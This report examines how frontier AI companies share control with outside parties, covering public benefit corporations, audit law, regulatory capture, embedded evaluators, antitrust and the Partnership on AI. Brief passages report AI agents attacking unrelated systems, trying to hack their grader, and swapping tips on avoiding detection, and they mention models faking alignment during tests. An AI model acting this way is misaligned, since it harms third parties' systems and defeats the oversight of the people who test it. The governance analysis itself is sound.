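# Sharing Control of AI Companies with Independent Parties: What Has Been Tried and Whether It Changed Their Behaviour

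## What sharing control with outsiders means

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and by default their executives and directors decide how to do it. Sharing control means giving a part in making or checking those decisions to people who neither work for the company nor represent its investors. Companies have tried this since 2016, when several of them set up the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose board divided its seats equally between companies and outsiders. By late 2026, outside evaluators were working inside some of the leading companies. These arrangements differ greatly in how much power they give outsiders, which is hard to tell from the word "independent" because a company can apply it to an adviser, a tester or a trustee.

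### What a frontier company decides, and who can overrule it

A frontier company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, so a model drops out of the category as its rivals improve. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an AI safety law, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law places heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

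The decisions that matter most are what to train, how to test it, when to release it and what to disclose, and within the law the company makes all four alone. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, describes third-party testing as something its members do "where appropriate". A company may also use a model internally without releasing it. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators would have to say so, but would not break that law.

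Directors can overrule the executives, and shareholders can replace the directors, though this is a weak check where a founder holds most of the votes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, described the board as "elected by and accountable to shareholders" in its *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). Courts can intervene when shareholders sue, but judges give directors considerable discretion. Regulators can act where a legislature has given them a rule to enforce. Customers and the wider public have no formal say unless the law gives them one.

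Some companies reduce shareholders' control by changing their legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware first allowed the form in 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen such companies that trade on public markets or plan to, and finds the form in industries from consumer products to AI.

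However, the form gives the public no way to hold the company to its purpose. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

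*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling on these directors' duties, which a Delaware judge issued in July 2026. Two existing investors had put in money on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who negotiated the deal. The judge dismissed the claims. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value for shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests. The law also protects their decision if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The form therefore expands directors' discretion much more than it expands anyone's power to compel them.

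### Self-governance, oversight, shared leadership and regulation

Self-governance covers the rules and checks that a company or industry sets for itself and can change without outside consent. The usual example is a company's own safety policy. Voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law directly enforces, also count, even when a company makes them in front of a president or prime minister.

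Third-party oversight is examination or control of a company by an outside body that does not represent its investors. One example is SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks before their release. Shared leadership gives outsiders part of the decision-making power, such as half the seats on a board. Government regulation is based on law. In California, for example, the attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks the state's AI safety act.

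Real arrangements often mix these. In California, large developers govern themselves to the extent that each writes its own safety framework and can change it at will. But the state requires a developer to follow its framework while it is in force, and can punish it for failing to do so. The developer must also publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

### From advice to veto

Outsiders can be given the power to advise a company, see its internal information, publish, appoint directors or block a decision, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The company is free to follow or ignore an adviser's opinion.

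Access to internal information is more useful, because outsiders with only the public product can judge only what the company chose to release. SecureBio, for instance, requests versions of a model without safety filters, to measure what the model could do if a user got past them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also examine training processes and governance records, and interview staff. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems and staff. The fullest form of access is employee-like access, which is close to what the company's own risk assessors have.

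The right to publish lets outsiders get their findings to people who can act on them, such as customers, investors and lawmakers. It usually comes with a redaction right, which lets the company remove information from a report before publication. This can be reasonable, since a report on a model's dangers might contain trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. But without limits, a redaction right can turn into a veto over the report. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove poor results, and SecureBio discloses whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions. California sets comparable limits on what developers may redact from their own safety documents. They must have a reason such as trade secrecy or public safety, describe the redaction and justify it as far as that reason allows, and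 keep the full text for five years.

An outsider who appoints directors can influence everything the board decides, but only indirectly. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, regardless of who appointed them, and if the outsider's appointees are a minority, they can lose every vote. The power to block a decision, such as the release of a model, is stronger because the company can't ignore or outvote the outsider.

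This order ranks formal powers, and actual influence may not follow it. A damning public report can change a company's behaviour more than holding one vote out of nine does, and a veto is of little use to someone who doesn't know which decisions are being made.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

An evaluator that depends on the company for next year's budget is less independent than one that doesn't, even if both have the same right to publish. Asking six questions helps identify differences like this.

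1. Who appoints the outsiders? A company that picks its own examiners can pick lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A regulator can also narrow the choice: in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the EU's AI Office sought experts' views on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

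2. Who pays them? SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing for other work. It discloses which is which, and never accepts money that depends on the results. That rules out the crudest conflict of interest. The hope of being hired again is harder to write out of a contract.

3. What may they see? Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor has checked enough to rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and thought the top two not yet feasible.

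4. What may they publish? An outsider who can report only to the company is close to being its consultant. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

5. What may they decide? Some findings oblige the company to act. It can file the rest away.

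6. Who can end the arrangement? If the company can do so whenever it likes, the answers to the other five questions hold only for as long as the company is content with them.

### A familiar case: the company auditor

Companies that list their shares in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts, and they pay that firm themselves. This looks like a conflict of interest. Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but regulated almost everything else about the relationship, mainly through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of corporate scandals.

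Under the U.S. Code, a company's audit committee, rather than its management, chooses the auditor. The committee is made up of directors who may take no fee from the company beyond their pay as directors and may have no other affiliation with it. When the SEC wrote the detailed rules, it explained that managers face market pressure for short-term results, and that pay that depends on the share price can make this pressure worse. The committee also sets the auditor's fee, which the company must fund. The audit firm may not also sell the client bookkeeping, valuation, legal advice or several other services, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years.

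The auditor must see enough evidence to support an opinion on the accounts, and that opinion goes to investors. The auditor cannot rewrite the accounts or stop the company from doing anything, but it can withhold a clean opinion or resign. Under the U.S. Code, an auditor that finds a possible illegal act must first inform management and make sure that the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company does not correct it, and that failure is serious enough to warrant a non-standard audit report or a resignation, the auditor must report to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send the SEC its report within one more business day, even if it resigns.

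The audit committee can replace the auditor, but the law requires the company to have one. This is probably the most important of the six answers. Most of the others also come from statute. Outside assessors of AI companies, by contrast, typically get inside access through one-off private contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

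The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which works under the SEC, oversees auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report each time. Some criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two earlier reports because the firm had not fixed the problems in time.

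### Capture

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery if the overseer's staff come from the industry and expect to return to it, or if the overseer answers to politicians whom the industry has won over. From outside, capture is hard to tell apart from improvement in the industry, and the audit board's recent record shows why.

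In 2024 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms. In 2025 the figure was 8%. Between the publication of the two sets of results, the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the board, calculates in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that chance alone would produce a fall that large about once in 14,000 times. The firms had already been improving, but the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The reports' dates are also odd, because the board dated all four on the same day the previous year but spread them over nine weeks this time. Firms may contest a draft before publication, and Kramer suspects that one or more of them persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove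 findings.

This is speculation, as Kramer says, because the law keeps the exchanges between the firms and the board secret, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the published reports. Figures on discipline are also inconclusive. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, with penalties down by half, but the board had completed most of the 37 before its chair was forced out that July. The SEC's means of influence are clearer than the result. It could change who ran the board and how much money the board had, even though the board kept its legal powers after a proposal to abolish it passed the House of Representatives but dropped out of the bill in the Senate.

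## Arguments for and against giving outsiders a share of control

An overseer at risk of capture may still be better than none. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, which revived an old dispute about what such outsiders can achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting then. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer. The second was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

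Amodei wants to slow the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it. He proposes that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

### Companies in a race cannot check each other's promises

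The case for evaluators starts from competition between companies. Each gains by moving faster than its rivals, even if all would be better off moving carefully. A company might hold back if it knew the others were doing so, but it can't see inside them, and their announcements prove little. An evaluator inside each company could find out whether it was keeping its promises and tell everyone else. Amodei therefore calls evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

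In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow. But some may have disagreed with the idea. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By mid-2026 Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. In July AI workers asked in a letter for ways to verify a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

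An invented example shows how much verification has to achieve. Two companies each choose to be careful or fast, and the table gives the payoff to the company that chooses the row.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Fast** | 4 | 2 |

A company gains 1 by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and get 2 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term in its headline. Even a sincere promise from the rival doesn't change the outcome, because a company that believes it still does better by going fast.

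Now suppose that an evaluator works at each company, and that public exposure costs a fast company 4 in lost customers, staff and goodwill. The evaluator has to detect the haste and then publish it, so care pays only if

chance of detection × chance of publication × 4 > 1.

If evaluators detect haste half the time and always publish, a company that goes fast has an expected loss of 2, so both companies are careful. If redactions or the fear of losing a contract cut the chance of publication to 0.4, the expected loss falls to 0.8 and both go fast again, even though the evaluators are just as skilled. If the public reacted less strongly, so that exposure caused a loss of only 2, the expected loss would only equal the gain from going fast, even if evaluators always published.

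Companies that want to be careful need less policing. Suppose a company that moved fast while its rival was careful got 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because its leaders fear an accident. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, a company can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from being careful and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from moving fast, so being careful is better whenever *p* is above two-thirds. Evaluators then only have to reassure each company that the other is being careful, and no penalty is needed for a company found to be moving fast. How much power outsiders need therefore depends on the companies' motives, which are hard to see from outside.

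Both versions work only if the evaluator is still there when the company has something to hide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives to METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei named as an example. The same is true of any voluntary agreement. But rivals would notice if a company sent its evaluators away, and could infer that it was hiding something.

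### The race to the top

Verification restrains only the companies that accept it. Amodei expects competition to bring others in through what he calls a race to the top, which he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

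The September promise was a quick test of this. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post from the same day in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. However, a rival can copy an announcement quickly, and job candidates are less likely to notice the terms that matter most in the two-company example, such as who controls publication.

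Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field by leading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic days before the essay appeared and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei also asks governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, so he does not seem to expect setting an example to be enough.

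### What the company knows and the public does not

A company knows far more about its models than anyone outside it. It can't publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, and it chooses which of the rest to publish. An outside evaluator who sees the secret material can publish a conclusion about the risks without revealing that material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out most of this reasoning. The point about selection comes from Amodei's September essay, where he wrote that Anthropic's model documentation and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

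In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository for open-source AI. Nolan reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier incident, in which rogue agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips for avoiding detection.

Anthropic's stated aim is for outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Even then, the public would learn from them only what they publish, and would have to trust that they asked for the right documents. If the evaluators are really independent, the public gains a second source with less reason to distort the truth.

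### Consent beyond shareholders

Some risks from AI fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. People should have a say in decisions that could seriously harm them, and a company's directors do not represent them, so somebody else should take part in those decisions. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Nolan. If the risk is anywhere near that, leaving the decision to shareholders is hard to defend. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI.

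But the public did not choose METR either, nor does it choose trustees appointed by a company. The argument from consent mainly supports democratic government. Outsiders can help by informing voters and lawmakers, or by giving them more time to decide. OpenAI's position is close to this view. It wants governments to set the rules, and new institutions to evaluate frontier AI and give policymakers reliable information.

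### Secrets, delay, expertise and accountability

Another argument against giving outsiders access is that secrets are more likely to leak when more people have them, and a company can't take back a leaked model. Anthropic shares this worry but treats it as a reason to involve outsiders. It can't show its secrets to everyone, so it shows them to a few evaluators. A few evaluators probably add little to the risk a company already runs with its own staff. The risk is greater if one body examines several competitors, because it then holds all their secrets. Letting a company redact reports before publication gives some protection against leaks through those reports.

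Outside review takes time, which in a race can let a less careful company or another country take the lead. Felstead notes that Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Amodei answers that some delay is the purpose, and that companies could keep their commercial advantage and the United States its lead if the slowdown were coordinated. The objection also applies mainly to outsiders who can block a release, since evaluators who work alongside the staff and publish later need not delay it.

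Few people outside the companies have the skills to assess a frontier model. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to share its trainers' aims. Karpf thinks that pay will make it hard to find experts who are also independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, and that matching the salary would require money from funders who are deeply invested in the company. However, checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes less skill than inventing those tests, so outsiders can do part of the job even if they are less skilled than the company's engineers.

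*The AI power paradox*, an essay on the website of Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI's complexity and speed will make it almost impossible for governments to write relevant rules in reasonable time. If so, private experts may have to do that work for a while.

Independent overseers, such as trustees, may also answer to nobody, whereas directors answer to shareholders and regulators answer to elected politicians. If the company could dismiss its overseers, they would answer to the company they are meant to oversee, which is Gyges's complaint about METR. A legislature can avoid both problems by setting who appoints the overseers, how long they serve and what they must publish. Without a law, overseers can at least publish their funding, terms and findings so that others can judge them.

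### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint promise to stop developing models looks much like an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a defence. When an association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead adds that a pause needs commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties to work, and that these features prove the companies made an agreement.

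The legal risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which companies pause work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Each company decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk here, because nobody has agreed to anything.
- The companies formally agree to pause. This is the riskiest version.
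- Each company signs a contract with a shared auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- The law requires the pause. The antitrust problem then largely disappears.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

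Lawyers disagree about how much protection from antitrust law the companies need. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about waivers would suggest. Some critics distrust the companies' request for protection. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

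This objection barely applies to a company that admits evaluators on its own and lets them publish. In the two-company example, exposure works without any agreement because each company responds to it separately. The objection applies much more strongly to Amodei's proposal for joint limits on speed.

### The case for law instead

Karpf wants the law to require outside checks on AI companies. He argues that companies pursue profit and will revise a voluntary check when it gets in their way, and that monitors who depend on an industry's money come to serve its interests. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He thinks Anthropic's plan looks more like the relationship between Enron, an energy company that collapsed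 in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

The comparison with banks is good. Enron supports him less, because US law already required the company to have an outside auditor. The law did too little to make the auditor independent, which Congress addressed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Amodei doesn't oppose compulsion either, and in November he outlined principles for legislation. Karpf had already argued that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its rivals.

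Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, reached a similar conclusion from experience. Their 2024 article in The Economist, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, called for regulation to tame market forces. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance*, they argued that even OpenAI's unusual structure had not withstood the profit motive. They generalise from a single company, and they lost the dispute they describe. But their failure is stronger evidence than an evaluator's would be, because they had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, which no evaluator has.

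Voluntary arrangements may do harm by giving companies credibility. *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (Benkler, 2019, Nature) made this case about research money. The US National Science Foundation, a government research funder, had started a $7.6 million programme with Amazon on fairness in AI. Benkler calculated that this sum was 0.03% of Amazon's research and development spending for 2018. He argued that the programme gave Amazon the legitimacy of the foundation's process and weakened public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. The foundation did not let Amazon help select the grants, but the company could still promote the projects that suited it.

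Benkler would let companies take part because they have the data and the expertise, but he wants governments to make them share data with publicly funded researchers. Governments may not pay for that research, however, and then the only scrutiny may be what companies fund. Anthropic partly agrees with him. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government money would be better.

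### Self-regulation that heads off regulation

A company may accept some oversight to avoid having to accept much more. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for pollution as a three-stage game. First, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see the cuts and decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter law. If they do, the companies lobby too, and how much the law requires depends on the pressure from both sides. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

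Total pollution control is *Z* = *Z*<sub>V</sub> + *Z*<sub>M</sub>, where *Z*<sub>V</sub> is voluntary and *Z*<sub>M</sub> is mandatory. Consumers stay out of politics if *Z*<sub>V</sub> alone leaves them at least as well off as a larger *Z* would after they paid to campaign for it. Companies therefore try to cut pollution just enough to keep consumers out. They regulate themselves to prevent a law only when the cost to consumers of organising is neither very high nor very low. If it is very high, companies face no threat and do nothing. If it is very low, satisfying consumers may be too expensive, and companies may not try.

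Consumers can gain when companies make voluntary cuts to head off a law. Under the model's conditions, a voluntary cut reduces the later legal requirement by less than its own size, so consumers would get a larger total cut if they fought for a law. If they still prefer not to fight, they must be better off than they would have been without the voluntary cut. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that both sides then do better than they would in a political contest, because they save the cost of lobbying. The model also supports letting companies agree on voluntary cuts, because they can head off laws in more situations if they coordinate.

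The conclusion may not carry over to AI. In the model, voluntary cuts are visible and binding, as when a company builds cleaner technology into its factory. An AI company can change its safety policy, and the public can't easily see whether the company follows it. Evaluators could make a company's safety efforts more visible, but they can't make them binding if the company can dismiss the evaluators. Consumers could also lose if self-regulation weakened their threat to push for a law. The borrowed credibility that Benkler describes could have that effect.

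Maxwell and colleagues also tested for the effect using data on US releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% from 1987 to 1992 although no regulation covered them. The study used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. States where more people belonged to these groups had lower releases, even after the study allowed for the possibility that pollution made people join. The cuts were voluntary, but the federal government had required companies to disclose their releases since 1987. Heading off laws can't be the only motive either, because companies often join voluntary environmental agreements without a strong threat of regulation, according to *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.

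Anthropic's behaviour is hard to classify. It asks for legislation, but its own draft of a federal bill, leaked in 2026, would have overridden a great deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) did not think the draft was clearly better than no bill.

### What the cases should show

Each argument implies something about how companies and outsiders behave.

| If this argument is right | The cases should show |
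|---|---|
| Verification restrains a race | Companies become more careful when outsiders can detect and publish broken promises, but not when the company controls publication |
| Competition can drive a race to the top | Rivals copy good practices, including the terms that constrain them, even when no law is likely |
| Outsiders narrow the information gap | Evaluators with inside access publish important problems that the company had left out |
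| Decisions need wider consent | Outsiders with a public mandate win changes that a company's own appointees do not |
| Outsiders endanger secrets | Leaks trace back to outsiders |
| Outsiders cause delay | Companies that give outsiders a veto release later and lose ground |
| Outsiders lack expertise | Outsiders miss problems that staff knew about, or leave for jobs at the companies |
| Overseers answer to nobody | Overseers make serious mistakes and nobody can remove them |
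| Antitrust law prevents coordination | Companies admit evaluators one by one but avoid binding promises to each other |
| Only law works | Companies weaken or end voluntary arrangements when these become costly, while legal duties last |
| Outsiders lend credibility | Companies advertise the outsiders' involvement but decide as before |
| Self-regulation heads off laws | Companies offer oversight when lawmakers threaten to act and lose interest when the threat fades |

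Companies may volunteer for oversight because of a race to the top or because they want to head off laws, and timing can help distinguish the two. In a race to the top, companies would probably act soon after a rival does and keep the practice when politicians lose interest. The events of September 2026 are poor evidence for either explanation, because Altman matched Amodei's promise while US politicians were also discussing urgent regulation.

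## The Partnership on AI and its equally divided board

On 28 September 2016, ten years before the promises of September 2026, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind announced a nonprofit that would study AI's effects, recommend good practice and publish its research under an open licence. They named it the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, usually shortened to the Partnership on AI. In their announcement, reprinted in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, the companies promised to "share leadership with independent third-parties", such as academics and advocates for users, and to give companies and outsiders equal representation on the board. The new body did not intend to lobby governments.

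The companies offered outsiders a part in leading the nonprofit, but not in running the companies themselves. Early supporters did not describe the Partnership as a check on anyone. Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that it would help to "improve customer trust and benefit society". The philosopher Nick Bostrom welcomed it as a forum where technology leaders could share good practice, according to Conn's *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016).

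### Who sits on the board

In January 2017 Apple joined the founding companies, and six outsiders joined six company employees on the board. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) lists the outsiders, who came from the University of California, Berkeley, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, an economics institute, an association of AI researchers and OpenAI. OpenAI's representative was Dario Amodei, then a research scientist there. Only company employees had led the Partnership until then, so the companies presumably chose the first outsiders.

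The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and nonprofit organisations. Google and DeepMind share a seat, which stops one corporate group from holding two of the companies' votes. Founding companies' directors serve limited terms on behalf of their employers, according to the Partnership's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*. When Yann LeCun of Facebook left, another Facebook employee replaced him. SiliconANGLE reported that Apple gained the right to appoint one of its employees to the board in exchange for its backing. That right may have lapsed, because US tax forms require a nonprofit to explain any power that others have to appoint its directors, and the Partnership's return for 2024 contains no such explanation.

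Equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors do not guarantee that half the board is independent of the industry. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so Amodei, who worked there, counted as a nonprofit director. But Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) noted that OpenAI had support from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Microsoft and Amazon already had seats on the board. OpenAI has since become one of the largest frontier AI companies.

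The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists 17 of the organisation's 19 voting directors as independent. Most of the directors who worked for companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft must be among the 17. They can count as independent because the form defines independence by a director's financial ties to the nonprofit, regardless of who else employs them.

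People from the companies also chaired the board from 2017 until 2026. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair every year from 2017 to 2023. Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him.

### Who pays

The founding companies started the Partnership with multi-year grants, and every company that has joined since makes an annual contribution. Under the rules in the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, these payments are charitable gifts for general support, so a company can't reserve its money for one project or receive a service in return. This makes it harder to buy a favourable finding, but a company that dislikes the Partnership's work can still leave and stop contributing.

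Baidu, the only Chinese company to have joined the partnership, left. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* reports that it blamed high membership fees and its own financial troubles. There is no sign that Baidu was trying to influence the research, but its departure shows that a member can stop paying when it likes.

A reserve gives some protection against this, and the Partnership began with a large one. According to ProPublica's figures, it took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent $3.8 million. It then spent more than it received in each of the next five years, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Its net assets at the end of 2018 would have covered nearly two years of spending at the following year's rate, but by the end of 2023 they would have covered only about ten months. It ran a surplus in 2024, when it received $9.0 million and spent $8.4 million.

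The Partnership on AI reports that companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy supplied 47%. No single company appears able to close the organisation by withdrawing, although several leaving together probably could.

### Half the votes, but on what?

The board guides the Partnership's strategy, approves new partners and sets the chief executive's pay. If it decides by simple majority, either the outsiders or the company directors can block any proposal by voting together, but each group needs at least one vote from the other to pass one. Equal seats therefore gave outsiders substantial power over the Partnership itself.

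However, directors may not decide what a project finds or recommends. The rule is meant to stop a founding company from suppressing a recommendation that would hurt its profits. It also restricts the outside directors, so a civil liberties lawyer on the board can't insist that a report recommend a ban. Staff write the papers with help from partner organisations. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* notes that the Partnership rarely reveals which members contributed to a policy paper, so readers can't easily tell whether a company softened the text.

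The conflict-of-interest policy doesn't fill this gap. According to the tax return, it requires directors to disclose a financial interest in a transaction or arrangement that the Partnership is considering. The return's description doesn't cover the different case of a director whose employer would lose sales if companies followed a recommendation.

The board has no power over the member companies. If every outside director thought Meta should delay a new model, they could try to persuade the board to make model releases a priority for the Partnership's work, and the staff might then publish guidance recommending more testing. Meta could still release the model without doing that testing. Members endorse a set of principles, which include accountability to a broad range of people, but they promise only to "endeavor to uphold" them.

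The Partnership's published governance rules also give neither directors nor staff a right to see a member's unreleased models, test results or internal documents, so what the outsiders learn depends on what companies choose to bring to meetings. Each company can also leave whenever it wants.

### What it produced

In May 2017 the Partnership announced 22 new partners, 14 of them nonprofits, and plans for working groups that would develop good practice by topic and industry. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) raised the question of how much influence the nonprofits would have when a recommendation conflicted with the companies' business interests, which is still the right test of the Partnership's work.

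One early position paper opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. This was a clear stand on a contested question, but it posed little threat to the founding companies' business, because none of them depended on selling such tools to courts.

The Partnership's later work dealt more directly with its members' own products. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems. Because the database relies on public reports, a company can't keep an incident out by refusing to cooperate, but the database misses incidents that companies keep private. In 2023 the Partnership issued guidance on synthetic media (images, audio and video made or altered by AI) and on the release of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which many products run).

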